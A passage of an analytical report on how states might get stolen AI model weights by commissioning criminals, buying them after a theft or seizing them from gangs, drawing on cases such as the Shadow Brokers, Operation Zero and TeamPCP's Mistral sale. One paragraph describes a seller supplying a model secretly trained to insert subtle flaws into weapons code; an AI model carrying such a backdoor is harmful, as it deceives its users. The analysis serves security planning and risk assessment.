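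Large-scale use, such as running thousands of AI agents to speed up research, takes much more hardware. Chinese companies already train and run models such as Kimi K3, and smuggling adds to the chips they can get legally. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips. Assuming a rough price of $400,000 a server, that sum would buy more than 6,000, but the scheme's total value doesn't show how many arrived. Much less is publicly known about the hardware in Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the table compares the countries only roughly.

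| State | Main motive | Computing power | Its own services | Use of criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Military and intelligence work; its AI companies are weaker | Some, probably too little for very large-scale use | Very skilled, but stretched by war | Shelters gangs and gives them occasional jobs |
| China | Unreleased models and faster AI research | By far the most of the four | Very skilled and numerous | Prefers contractors |
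| North Korea | Money, hacking and weapons research | Probably very little | Very skilled at theft | Its own hackers commit the crimes |
| Iran | Military work, hacking and surveillance | Probably little | Capable, but below Russia and China | State-linked hackers work with ransomware groups |

This comparison gives some support to the idea that the better a state can use stolen weights, the less it needs criminal gangs to steal them. China has the most chips and could send its own intelligence services or contractors. Iran has far fewer chips, and some of its hackers already work with ransomware groups.

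The idea fits Russia and North Korea less well. Russia has some of the most capable state hackers in the world and still uses criminals, because they are cheap, numerous and within its reach. North Korea probably has very few chips but doesn't need an independent gang. Having few chips also wouldn't matter much to a state that only wanted to search a rival's model for weaknesses or use it to help a few dozen hackers.

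Russia therefore seems the most likely of the four to use a criminal group, and more likely to use one to gain access than to carry out the whole theft. It has gangs at home, officers who already talk to them, and its own operators to take over once a gang has broken in.

The idea fails most clearly for a state outside the four that has plenty of chips and money but few skilled hackers. The United Arab Emirates, home of the contractor Dark Matter, is building large data centres for AI. A state in that position would have a use for the weights and a reason to pay outsiders to steal them. It would probably choose a contractor over a gang, since it could afford one. The theft would also be a serious risk, because the American government could cut off the state's supply of chips if it found out.

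## Buying weights after a theft

A state with money and chips but few skilled hackers could also wait until someone else steals a model and then buy the files. It would pay nothing for failed attempts, and a secret purchase wouldn't make it legally responsible for the break-in. But the sale itself is difficult because thieves and buyers have good reasons to distrust each other.

### Why stolen secrets are hard to sell

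A buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and then has no reason to pay. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for inventions in 1962. Inventors get round it with patents and confidentiality agreements, which a thief can't use. A thief can show part of what he has, but the buyer then has to guess whether the rest is as good.

The seller also can't prove that he has kept no copy, or that he hasn't already sold one. A dishonest seller can promise exclusivity too, so a sensible buyer won't pay much extra for that promise.

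The buyer or the seller may be working for the police. An undercover officer can pose as a buyer to identify the thieves, or as a seller to find out which governments are interested. Buyers and sellers therefore tend to use aliases, and someone who can discard an alias loses little by cheating.

All of this lowers the price that a careful state should pay. Let g be the chance that the files are genuine and complete, V the value of having the only copy, and x the share of that value the state expects to lose because others have copies. As before, q is the chance of exposure and R the damage exposure would do. The most the state should pay is:

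B = g × (1 − x) × V − q × R

Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, though he doubts the weights are worth that much. The table uses $100 million for V and assumes a 5 percent chance of an exposure that would cost the state $200 million. The other figures are also invented.

| Offer | g | x | Most the state should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown seller, no test | 10% | 40% | Nothing |
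| State tests the files, but other copies probably exist | 95% | 40% | $47 million |
| State tests the files and has good reason to believe it has the only copy | 95% | 10% | $75.5 million |
| State tests the files, but the seller will soon publish them | 95% | 90% | Nothing |

A test makes the biggest difference. Without one, the risk of exposure alone outweighs what the state can expect to gain.

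### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed to have hacking tools belonging to the Equation Group, a team that researchers link to the American NSA. It published some of the tools as a free sample. WGBH (2016) reported that Matt Suiche, a security researcher who analysed them, thought they appeared to be a compilation of tools the NSA had used. The group then offered the rest at auction.

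Sophos (2016), a security company, described the auction's terms. Bidders had to send bitcoin to a public address. The highest bidder would get the files, but the group would keep the losing bids too. It would end the auction whenever it liked, and bidders couldn't find out beforehand what they were bidding for. Its answer to anyone who wondered why they should trust it began "No trust, risk." If the bids totaled one million bitcoin, then worth more than half a billion dollars, the group would release files to everybody.

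These terms gave bidders very little reason to bid. Because losing bidders forfeited their money, unlike in an ordinary auction, a bidder with a 20 percent chance of winning files worth $1 million to it should have bid at most $200,000. If it also thought the group had only a 10 percent chance of delivering, it should have bid at most $20,000.

By 3 October the group had received 1.76 bitcoin, or about $1,082, according to Naked Security's *No-one wants to buy the Shadow Brokers' stolen NSA tools* (2016). The tools were about three years old, and the NSA had adjusted its sensors to detect anyone who used them, so a foreign intelligence service that bought them might have given itself away.

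Two weeks later the group called off the auction. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* reported that it now wanted 10,000 bitcoin, about $6.3 million, to publish the password to the files. This gave potential buyers even more reason to wait, since a published password would also work for those who hadn't contributed. In December the group tried direct sales, at 1 to 100 bitcoin per tool or 1,000 bitcoin for everything. In January 2017 it offered a set of Windows hacking tools for 750 bitcoin, and soon afterwards announced it was giving up.

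In April it gave the tools away, publishing the password to the auctioned files on 8 April and releasing a set of Windows tools six days later. The second release included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

In May, WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, locked more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In June, NotPetya used the same tool, among others, to spread from Ukraine to large companies elsewhere. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. If they were right, both states used a tool that the Shadow Brokers had spent months trying to sell, and there is no sign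 that either had paid the group for it.

After the free release, the group went back to selling. From June 2017 it offered further tools through a monthly subscription, initially priced at 100 units of the cryptocurrency Zcash, or a little over $20,000. By then it was clear that the group had real tools. Two security researchers started raising money online to buy the first instalment and warn the makers of the affected software, but they dropped the plan within days because they worried about the legal risk of buying stolen tools.

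It is still unclear who the Shadow Brokers were and whether they mainly wanted money. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2017) repeated his earlier argument that ordinary thieves don't steal such files, keep them secret for three years and then announce the theft. He thought Russia was behind the release, as a warning to the Obama administration against imposing sanctions over the Democratic National Committee hack. Fortune (2016) reported that the tools seemed genuine but the auction didn't, and discussed the theory that the source was an NSA insider.

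If the seller was an intelligence service sending a message, it may not have cared whether anyone bid. The small proceeds are therefore poor evidence of what governments would pay for stolen secrets in general. They are better evidence of how public sales by strangers on one-sided terms turn out, because a real thief offering the same terms would also have struggled to attract bids.

### The attempt to buy the tools back

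American intelligence officers reportedly tried to buy some of the stolen tools. The New York Times reporter Matthew Rosenberg explained in WFAE's *How U.S. Spies Tried And Failed To Retrieve Stolen Cyberweapons* (2018) that the NSA was still struggling in early 2017 to work out what it had lost. Even an incomplete set of the tools would have shown the agency what it needed to protect against.

The seller was a Russian with connections to both criminals and Russian intelligence, and the Americans had dealt with him before. *U.S. spies paid $100K to mysterious Russian who promised damaging info* (Global News, 2018), which carries Reuters' summary of Rosenberg's story, reports that somebody delivered $100,000 to a Berlin hotel room in September 2017 as the first part of an agreed $1 million. Instead of the tools, the Russian provided bank records, emails and supposed Russian intelligence data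 about Donald Trump and his associates, some of it possibly fabricated. The officers said they had told him they didn't want this material. They ended the deal because they feared it was a Russian operation to cause trouble in Washington.

The CIA told AFP that the claim it had lost $100,000 this way was "patently false," according to *US spies paid 'Russians' $100k for stolen NSA tools* (2018). Rosenberg's account is more than a rumour, because it draws on American and European officials, the Russian himself and messages the newspaper had reviewed, but the details remain in dispute.

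If the account is accurate, some of the world's best-resourced spies paid a deposit before testing what they were buying and got nothing they wanted. They also couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a criminal or a rival service. A state that bought model weights would face a similar danger. An American agency posing as a gang could offer a genuine model that it had first trained to misbehave in certain circumstances, for example by inserting subtle flaws into code for weapons. The training might be very hard to detect, because the model would behave normally in every other situation.

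A developer might also have a reason to answer a thief's offer. If it had lost its logs, it might not know whether the thief had copied its weights. It could check a sample against its own weights to find out, though paying wouldn't undo the theft.

### Mistral's code for $25,000

In May 2026 the French developer Mistral was among the victims of TeamPCP's poisoned TanStack packages. The group then offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, roughly five gigabytes. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group wanted $25,000, would negotiate, and promised to sell to only one buyer. If it found no buyer within a week, it would publish everything for free. Mistral could also buy the files, and CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) adds that the group promised to delete them if the company paid.

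The price works out to about $55 per repository. TeamPCP offered GitHub's own code that month on similar terms, for at least $50,000. The Hacker News' *GitHub Breached* (2026) quotes the group's promise to "shred the data" after one sale.

The deadline gave outside buyers who only wanted to read Mistral's code little reason to pay, because they could wait a week and get it for free. The threat to publish put much more pressure on Mistral, which a leak could harm. So although the group advertised an exclusive sale, the offer worked much like extortion. A government or rival company might still have paid if it valued keeping the code from everyone else.

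The group advertised source code, not model weights. It listed repositories such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "mistral-inference-internal," and said the files covered training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), testing and future projects. Nobody had independently verified these claims when Hackread published *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

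Mistral confirmed part of the story: attackers had compromised a system for managing its code and briefly contaminated some software packages it publishes for programmers. In its own security notice, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its global infrastructure. It denied that the attackers had reached its core code repositories, its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments.

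The names in the listing don't necessarily contradict that denial. A repository can contain training code without giving anyone access to the computers used for training, and Mistral may not consider that code essential. A sample from the attackers contained fairly ordinary code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. The sample suggests the group had real files, but a buyer mainly interested in training methods would have learned little about whether the group had those too.

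In mid-September, another seller, using the name mrwho, offered Mistral's source code on a criminal forum and accepted only Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. Mistral denied any new intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) found that the repository names matched the list from May, so the seller was probably reselling the old files or running a scam.

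If these were the old files, at least one more person had a copy four months after TeamPCP promised to sell only one copy. A customer could have bought them in May and resold them, a member of the group could have kept a copy, or the files could have leaked. It is unclear which of these happened, or whether anybody bought the files in May. If it was a scam, a stranger was using a public list of stolen files to advertise files they didn't have, which is easy when customers can't check what they are buying.

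Australian police arrested two alleged core members of TeamPCP, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August after an investigation with the FBI, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The arrests came three months after the sale, and a government that had answered the offer in May might now have to worry about what the two had kept on their computers. For that government, the risk of exposure would have mattered far more than the $25,000 price.

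### Peter Williams and his broker

A broker can solve some of these problems. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools only for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the broker advertises that it resells to customers including the Russian government.

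The US Treasury later confirmed that the broker was Operation Zero. Williams wrote to the company under the name John Taylor. It is unclear whether the company ever knew who he was, but they did business for more than three years. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes how the contracts worked.

Operation Zero tested the code before it paid the main sum, so it didn't have to take Williams's word that the code worked. It then made further payments if the code kept working, which gave him a reason to maintain it. In one contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In the last contract, from June 2025, Operation Zero promised $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000. Williams ran the risk that the broker would test the code and not pay. But Operation Zero had reason to pay, because both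 sides stood to gain from further contracts and it also needed other suppliers to trust it.

The broker also published its prices. In September 2023 it announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits and that the end user was a "non-NATO country," according to Zetter (2025), in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. That December, Williams signed a $2 million contract, which was consistent with those prices. He didn't have to find a government customer himself or guess what it would pay.

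Operation Zero did nothing to guarantee exclusivity. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he continued selling. The US Treasury, quoted by MeriTalk, said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user." Brokers make their money by reselling, so a state that needs the only copy of something should be wary of buying it through a broker.

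Resale also helped expose the theft. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software, and it started an internal inquiry. Williams oversaw the investigator. He sold another tool in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the case. He confessed when agents confronted him with their evidence, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The contracts were worth more than $4 million to him, of which he received at least $1.3 million. He admitted costing his employer $35 million.

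Stolen tools can keep spreading to new users after the first sale. Daring Fireball's *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026) quotes Google's account of Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits used in 2025 first by a customer of a surveillance company, then by a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally by criminals working from China. Google didn't know how the kit had passed between them but suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Nobody has shown that the kit came from Williams.

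Williams was an insider, so his case doesn't show that a gang could earn a broker's trust. But the US government also sanctioned Oleg Kucherov. It accuses him of helping Operation Zero's owner and believes he is a member of the Trickbot ransomware gang. If both claims are true, a gang member already knew a broker that supplied the Russian state.

### How weights would differ

A seller could prove that weights are genuine more safely than he could prove that an exploit works. To demonstrate an exploit, he has to use it on something, and a skilled buyer watching may be able to work out the flaw. With weights, the seller can keep the files and let the buyer query the model. A few hundred answers show the buyer what the model can do while giving away only a tiny part of it.

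Answers alone could still mislead a buyer, because a fraudster who claimed to have the weights of a released model could secretly forward the questions to the developer's paid service, much as Moonshot forwarded its users' requests to Claude. To guard against this, the buyer could insist on a demonstration on machines with no outside connection, ask for output that the paid service doesn't provide (such as the model's probabilities for every possible next token), or ask questions that the developer's safeguards would block.

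An unreleased model is harder to identify because the buyer has nothing to compare it with, but identifying it matters less. A model that can do things no available model can is valuable wherever it came from. To test its abilities, the buyer would mainly have to write its own problems, so that the seller couldn't prepare the answers, and give the model enough time to work on difficult ones.

Demonstrating a one-trillion-parameter model takes about two large servers, which few gangs own. A gang could rent servers, which might leave records with the rental company, or the state could supply them. But whoever controls the servers could copy the weights during the demonstration, so a gang would be foolish to load the weights onto a government's servers before being paid.

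Payment in two parts would be simpler. The state could pay half after a remote demonstration and half once the delivered files ran on its own machines. The gang could deliver the files and never receive the second half, or the state could pay the first half and never receive the files. A broker that both sides wanted to use again could hold the money.

Weights also lose value differently from exploits. An exploit can suddenly become worthless if the vendor learns of the flaw and customers install the fix, which is why Operation Zero paid for support. A model's developer can't change a stolen copy, so the copy loses value more predictably, as better models appear. If the seller bargains for too long, it will lose most of its value before he sells it.

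The table uses the earlier formula for the value of stolen weights to show how much of that value would be lost to a delay. It assumes, as before, that open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, that the state has enough chips for all the intended work, and that it needs a month to get the model working after delivery.

| Time taken to agree a sale | Value if stolen on release day | Value if stolen two months before release |
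|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 0 | 2 |

The Shadow Brokers' auction lasted about two months before the group cancelled it. In that time, a released model would have lost eight-ninths of its value to this buyer, and an unreleased one nearly two-thirds. A gang selling a frontier model would therefore need to know its customer beforehand, or at least know a broker who did.

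Exclusivity may matter less for weights than for exploits. If a second buyer uses an exploit carelessly, the victim may discover the flaw and get it fixed, leaving the first buyer unable to use the exploit either. A second copy of a model doesn't stop the first from working. A second sale would still hurt a state that wanted a lead over the other buyer or needed the theft to stay secret. A state that only wanted a capable model for its own analysts might not mind much if several other governments had it too.

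The seller would also have few possible customers. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights. With so few customers, the seller can't expect bidding to raise the price much, and intelligence services can watch those countries closely.

### When a state would buy

A state with good hackers can compare the asking price with the cost of stealing the weights itself. If each attempt costs $10 million, RAND's upper figure for a standard state operation, and has a 20 percent chance of success, it will spend an average of:

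$10 million / 0.2 = $50 million

for each success, assuming that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. A tested copy at $20 million would be a bargain by comparison, even after some allowance for other copies and for the risk of exposure. The state would also get the model sooner. Its own operation might take a year, and the developer would probably have improved its defences after the gang's theft.

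This makes buying attractive in fairly few cases. As with any theft of weights, the model has to be well ahead of the alternatives, and the state needs the chips to run it. The seller also has to let the state test the model before paying most of the price, and the two sides have to agree within weeks. When these conditions hold, a state with few hackers of its own would have the strongest reason to buy.

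Buying also suits a state that values distance from the theft more than control over it. If a broker handles the deal, the thieves may never learn which government has the weights, so they can't reveal it if police arrest them. But using a broker also raises the risk that the broker sells the weights to others.

Training code and research plans would be easier to buy than weights. They are small, a buyer can judge them by reading a few files, and demonstrating them doesn't require a server full of expensive chips. A government with capable AI companies could afford to buy a lot of material that turned out to be worthless if prices were close to what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's files.

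### Thefts nobody ordered

If criminals came to believe that governments would pay for stolen weights, some might steal them without waiting for an order. i-Soon already did this with emails, which it sold to Chinese agencies after breaking in. A gang considering such a theft has to weigh its costs, K, against the chance π that it gets the weights and the chance s that it then finds a customer who pays. The theft makes sense only if the price is higher than:

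K / (π × s)

Suppose a gang starting from nothing would spend $1 million, RAND's upper limit for a top criminal operation, for a 5 percent chance of success. A gang that has already reached the storage servers by luck might need only another $50,000 for a 30 percent chance. The table shows the price each gang would need. The $50,000 and both chances of success are invented.

| Starting point | 20% chance of finding a customer | 80% chance of finding a customer |
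|---|---|---|
| No access | $100 million | $25 million |
| Already close to the weights | About $830,000 | About $210,000 |

If a gang knows that demand exists, the price it needs falls to a quarter in both rows, but this would probably change behaviour more in the second. Operation Zero's highest published price, $20 million, wouldn't quite be enough for a gang that has to start from nothing. The $240,000 it offered Williams for his first exploit would be enough for a gang that was already close to the weights and expected to find a customer.

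An employee with access could have even lower costs. Williams copied Trenchant's tools from a network with no internet connection onto a portable hard drive. He approached Operation Zero in April 2022, well before it announced its new prices, so those prices can't explain why he started. They may help explain why he continued, since his largest known contract came less than three months after the announcement. His case shows that an insider with a good job and a background in intelligence was willing to steal once he had found a reliable buyer, though one case can't show how many others a price list would tempt.

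A government that wanted such thefts could avoid ordering them by letting a broker advertise for weights on its behalf. This would still count as commissioning, but the thief might believe that no state was involved before the sale.

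## Seizing weights from criminals

Criminals who steal a model's weights to sell them may never get the chance, because a government that finds out about the theft can seize the weights. It can do this even if it didn't order the theft or previously know that the gang existed. It could arrest the thieves and confiscate their computers, demand the files under threat of arrest, recruit a member of the gang, or hack the servers where the files are stored.

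### Ways to take stolen files

Police who take over a gang's computers also get any stolen data stored on them. The National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world’s most harmful ransomware group* describes how British police and their partners took control of the systems used by LockBit, a Russia-based ransomware group. They obtained its source code and found data belonging to victims who had paid ransoms. The British wanted to shut LockBit down, but a government with other aims could keep stolen files and use them.

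A state can also get the weights more quietly by threatening the thief. F-Secure's *Are Cyber Privateers Russia’s Secret Weapon?* mentions a hacker who claimed that the Russian authorities had offered him a government job instead of a prison sentence. In The New York Times' *Russian Espionage Piggybacks on a Cybercriminal’s Hacking* (2017), Arkady Bukh, a New York lawyer who often represents Russian hackers, says that Russia tracks almost all of the hackers the United States indicts and keeps asking them for technical help. Both accounts concern demands for work, and handing over a file that the thief already has is a much smaller favour.

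The state could also recruit one gang member, who might copy the weights without the others noticing. FBI agents monitoring an infected computer once saw a suspect share a copy of his passport with someone they believed to be a Russian intelligence agent. A former FBI official told The New York Times that the agent was probably recruiting or protecting him. If the state pays its recruit, the seizure resembles a purchase, but the gang hasn't agreed to sell, and a bribe should cost much less than the gang's asking price. If the state gives him a new target, it is commissioning a theft. According to Arkady Bukh Law Firm's *Indictment details collusion between cyberthief and 2 Russian spies*, the FSB allegedly did this with Aleksey Belan, who had returned to Russia after avoiding extradition from Greece.

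Hacking the thieves needs neither their cooperation nor any police power over them. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the state needs | Who knows afterwards | Copies the thieves still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and confiscation | Power to arrest, and the passwords to any encrypted disks | The thieves and the police | Any they hid elsewhere |
| Demand under threat | A threat the thieves believe | The thieves | Probably at least one |
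| Recruiting a member | One willing member | The recruit | All of them |
| Hacking | A way into the right server | Perhaps nobody outside the service | All of them |

All four methods cost the state little more than some police or intelligence work. However, a state that often robs thieves gives them less reason to steal for sale. If a gang expects to lose the files to a state with probability z before it can sell them, the price it needs rises from K / (π × s), its costs divided by its chances of stealing and selling the weights, to:

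K / (π × s × (1 − z))

A 50 percent risk of seizure would double the price a gang needed, from $25 million to $50 million for one that started without access and was likely to find a customer. The risk would have less effect on a gang that came across the weights during an ordinary extortion campaign, because it would already have paid most of its costs. If a state copied the files secretly, it wouldn't discourage theft, because thieves would never learn to expect it.

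### Evidence from Russian gangs

Evgeniy Bogachev ran GameOver ZeuS, a botnet (a network of infected computers under criminals' control) built mainly to rob bank accounts. Sandee (*GameOver ZeuS*, 2015) documents searches of infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for secret government documents and information about intelligence staff. He thinks Bogachev himself was probably involved, but says it is speculation that this earned him protection. American officials later said that Russian intelligence was behind searches of this kind.

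In leaked Conti chats from April 2021, one member says he is downloading files from the mailbox of someone at Bellingcat and adds "NAVALNI FSB". The Intercept (2022) takes this as a sign that the FSB had ordered the hack, as an anonymous tip to Bellingcat had claimed, although it found no formal ties between Conti and the Russian government. The words could also just describe the files, because Bellingcat had investigated the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, in which FSB agents were implicated.

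In 2019 American authorities accused Maksim Yakubets, the leader of Evil Corp, of using his access to victims' computers to get confidential documents for the FSB. British, American and Australian police said in 2024 that his father-in-law, a former Russian intelligence official, had protected the group, and that the group had received orders to spy on NATO allies, according to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*. The British gave no further details of those orders, according to teiss' *UK sanctions cyber crime gang it says Russia charged with attacking NATO*. Western officials consider the case exceptional.

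If the allegations are true, Russian intelligence benefited from access that criminals already had. But the criminals may have cooperated willingly, so none of these cases is good evidence that an intelligence service took something from a gang without its consent. There is better evidence that spies have done this to other spies.

### Secret Blizzard

Secret Blizzard, also called Turla, is a hacking group that the American cybersecurity agency CISA attributes to Center 16 of Russia's FSB. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) concludes that the group used the tools or servers of at least six other groups over seven years, including both state hackers and criminals. Secret Blizzard also targeted servers where other hackers had stored stolen data, to collect the data for itself.

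From November 2022, Microsoft saw the Russian group Secret Blizzard breaking into the command-and-control servers of Storm-0156, a spying group based in Pakistan. Hackers use such servers to send orders to the malware on their victims' devices. Microsoft doesn't know how the Russians got in. They installed their own malware on the servers, including a program that recorded everything copied to the clipboard. They could then take over Storm-0156's malware and use it to put their own on the victims' devices.

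They did this in Afghanistan, where they reached devices at the foreign ministry, the intelligence directorate and consulates. They also gave some of their malware files names similar to those Storm-0156 used, possibly so that defenders would blame the Pakistani group.

In India, the Russian hackers mostly put malware on Storm-0156's servers, including some that held data stolen from Indian military and defence institutions, rather than on victims' devices. Microsoft saw them access a victim's desktop computer only once. Microsoft suggests that Russian leaders may have had political reasons for treating the two countries differently, that different parts of the FSB may have been responsible for each country, or that it may have missed some of the activity in India.

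The operation against the Indian data is the closest known parallel to seizing weights from criminals. Storm-0156 had already broken in, found the files and moved them out, so the Russians only had to get into its servers. But Storm-0156 is a spy group, not a criminal one, and Microsoft doesn't report how much of the stolen data the Russians copied.

Secret Blizzard also used a criminal botnet built with Amadey, malware that criminals mostly use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In a follow-up report, Microsoft describes how the Russians used Amadey in March and April 2024 to reach devices associated with the Ukrainian military. They first ran a program that collected information about the more promising devices, such as those connected through Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops use at the front. If a device still looked interesting, they installed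 a backdoor called Tavdig, which they used to install a second one, KazuarV2.

It is unclear whether the Russians bought access to the Amadey botnet from the criminals or seized it by secretly taking over part of the botnet. Their code made infected devices contact a separate Russian server, which Microsoft thinks could mean that they didn't directly control the criminals' server. In either case, they gained access to infected devices rather than to files the criminals had stolen.

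Microsoft sees drawbacks to using other hackers' footholds. The second group might not have chosen the same victims, and careless work by the first group can expose both groups. Microsoft also considers the method less useful against well-defended networks. These drawbacks matter much less to a state that only wants to copy files that have already left the victim's network.

### Buckeye

SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that researchers link Buckeye, another spying group, to China's Ministry of State Security. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that the group used a version of DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the NSA-linked Equation Group, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers didn't publish DoublePulsar until April 2017.

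Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, which exploited two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Microsoft did not fix one of them until March 2019.

Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. Buckeye's version seems to have been newer than the one the Shadow Brokers released, and it had an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have added. But Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's program for managing such tools, so it probably had only a few of the Equation Group's tools. Symantec suggests that Buckeye may have captured network traffic during an Equation Group attack and built its own version from what it found. It sees less technical evidence that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured server or that somebody in the Equation Group leaked them. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*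 reports that Symantec had never before seen attackers recover unknown tools used against them and then use those tools to attack others.

Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But somebody was still using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant in September 2018. Buckeye may have passed the tools to another group or continued working in secret.

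If Symantec's explanation is right, a state got a rival's secret tool without stealing or buying it. A skilled programmer may be able to rebuild a tool from the traces it leaves, but the same method wouldn't work for a frontier model, because nobody can rebuild one from a fragment of its weights. A state that wants stolen weights has to reach a place where the thieves keep all of them.

### Whether a state could seize weights in time

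To seize stolen weights, a state has to learn of the theft while the model is still worth having. A gang that threatens its victim in public alerts every intelligence service at once, and may leave them little time to act. TeamPCP, for example, set a one-week deadline for Mistral's code. If the thieves say nothing, a state will probably hear of the theft only if it is already watching them. Security experts told The New York Times that Russian agents appeared to have infiltrated criminal forums, which would help Russia detect such thefts.

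Delay reduces the value of seized weights, as it does for bought ones. In August 2024 Secret Blizzard used an infection that Storm-0156 had established five months earlier. Secret Blizzard may have known about the infection for months, so the gap doesn't show how fast it can work. But in the earlier example, a state that obtained weights five months after the theft would gain nothing, even if the thieves had taken the model two months before its release. An intelligence service already inside the gang's servers could avoid the delay by copying the weights as they arrived.

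The state also needs power over the thieves or their servers. Russia has such power over many gangs because it gives them a safe haven. A thief who faces prison has little bargaining power, but he could still hand over one copy and hide another. The officers who seize the weights could also keep a copy, so a government that doesn't trust its police would still be relying on unreliable agents.

Finally, the state would need a complete copy of the weights. Copying them from a gang's server would take as long as copying them from the developer's, but the gang's server is probably less well guarded. A ShinyHunters affiliate, for example, exposed the address of one. A more careful gang might encrypt the weights or split them between servers, and foreign police might find them before the state does.

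The table puts invented chances on these steps, each assuming that the previous ones succeeded.

| Step | Gang in the state's territory | Gang abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The state learns of the theft in time | 50% | 20% |
| It can reach the thieves or their servers | 90% | 40% |
| It gets a complete copy before a sale or leak | 80% | 60% |
| All three | 36% | 5% |

A gang also has to steal the weights first. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that a gang in the state's territory did so, the state's annual chance of seizing a model would be 3.6 percent. If a model were worth $100 million to the state, that chance would be worth $3.6 million a year. Seizure is far too unreliable for a state that needs a model by a certain date. But an intelligence service that already watches criminals for other reasons would need to spend very little more to be ready to seize one.

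### Thieves in other countries

Several of the groups that have come closest to AI companies seem to be partly or wholly outside the reach of Russian and Chinese police. For example, Australia arrested two alleged core members of TeamPCP. A foreign state couldn't threaten them with arrest unless they travelled, but it could hack their servers. It could also recruit one of them, as the FSB did when it paid the young Canadian hacker whom Good Authority describes.

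Where the servers are may matter more than where the thieves are. Criminals often rent space from hosting companies that ignore complaints from foreign police. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that the EU sanctioned two companies, Media Land and ML.Cloud, accusing them of leasing servers to ransomware and phishing groups. If a gang of Australians or Americans stored stolen weights with a company in Russia that ignored the FBI, the Russian authorities could still order the company to copy the disks.

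A state that hacks thieves abroad also runs little risk of exposure. The thieves can't complain to the police, and they may never notice that somebody else has the files. Because the state didn't order or pay for the original theft, an investigator would find no order or payment connecting the two. The main risks would be that people recognise the model in use, or that foreign police are secretly watching the same server. British police and the FBI were covertly investigating LockBit before they took it over, so they might have seen a spy break into its systems during that time.

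### Why motive is a poor guide

A state can seize weights from the gang that stole them, whatever the gang intended. So even if investigators correctly conclude that the gang acted only for money, they may be wrong to assume that no state will get the weights.

Suppose that investigators are certain that no state was involved in the theft, but that three governments watch gangs of this kind and each has a 10 percent chance of getting a copy. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one government gets the weights is:

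1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The figures are invented, and the chances probably aren't independent, since all three governments could get into a badly protected server and none could get into a well-protected one. That would make the true chance somewhat lower. Still, the risk would be considerable even if the thieves' motive were certain.

A ransom demand makes it more likely that the thieves are ordinary criminals, but it may also alert intelligence services to the theft and so make seizure by a state more likely. Paying the ransom doesn't remove this risk. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit didn't routinely delete stolen data after victims had paid. If a gang kept stolen weights in the same way, a state could still find a copy, perhaps months after the developer had paid. Even if police then arrested every member of the gang, the members might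 not know that a state had copied the files.

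## When to treat a criminal intrusion as possible state collection

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole design details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it, in an article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives had told employees in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners. They didn't report it to the FBI either, since they thought the culprit was acting alone and had "no known ties" to any foreign state.

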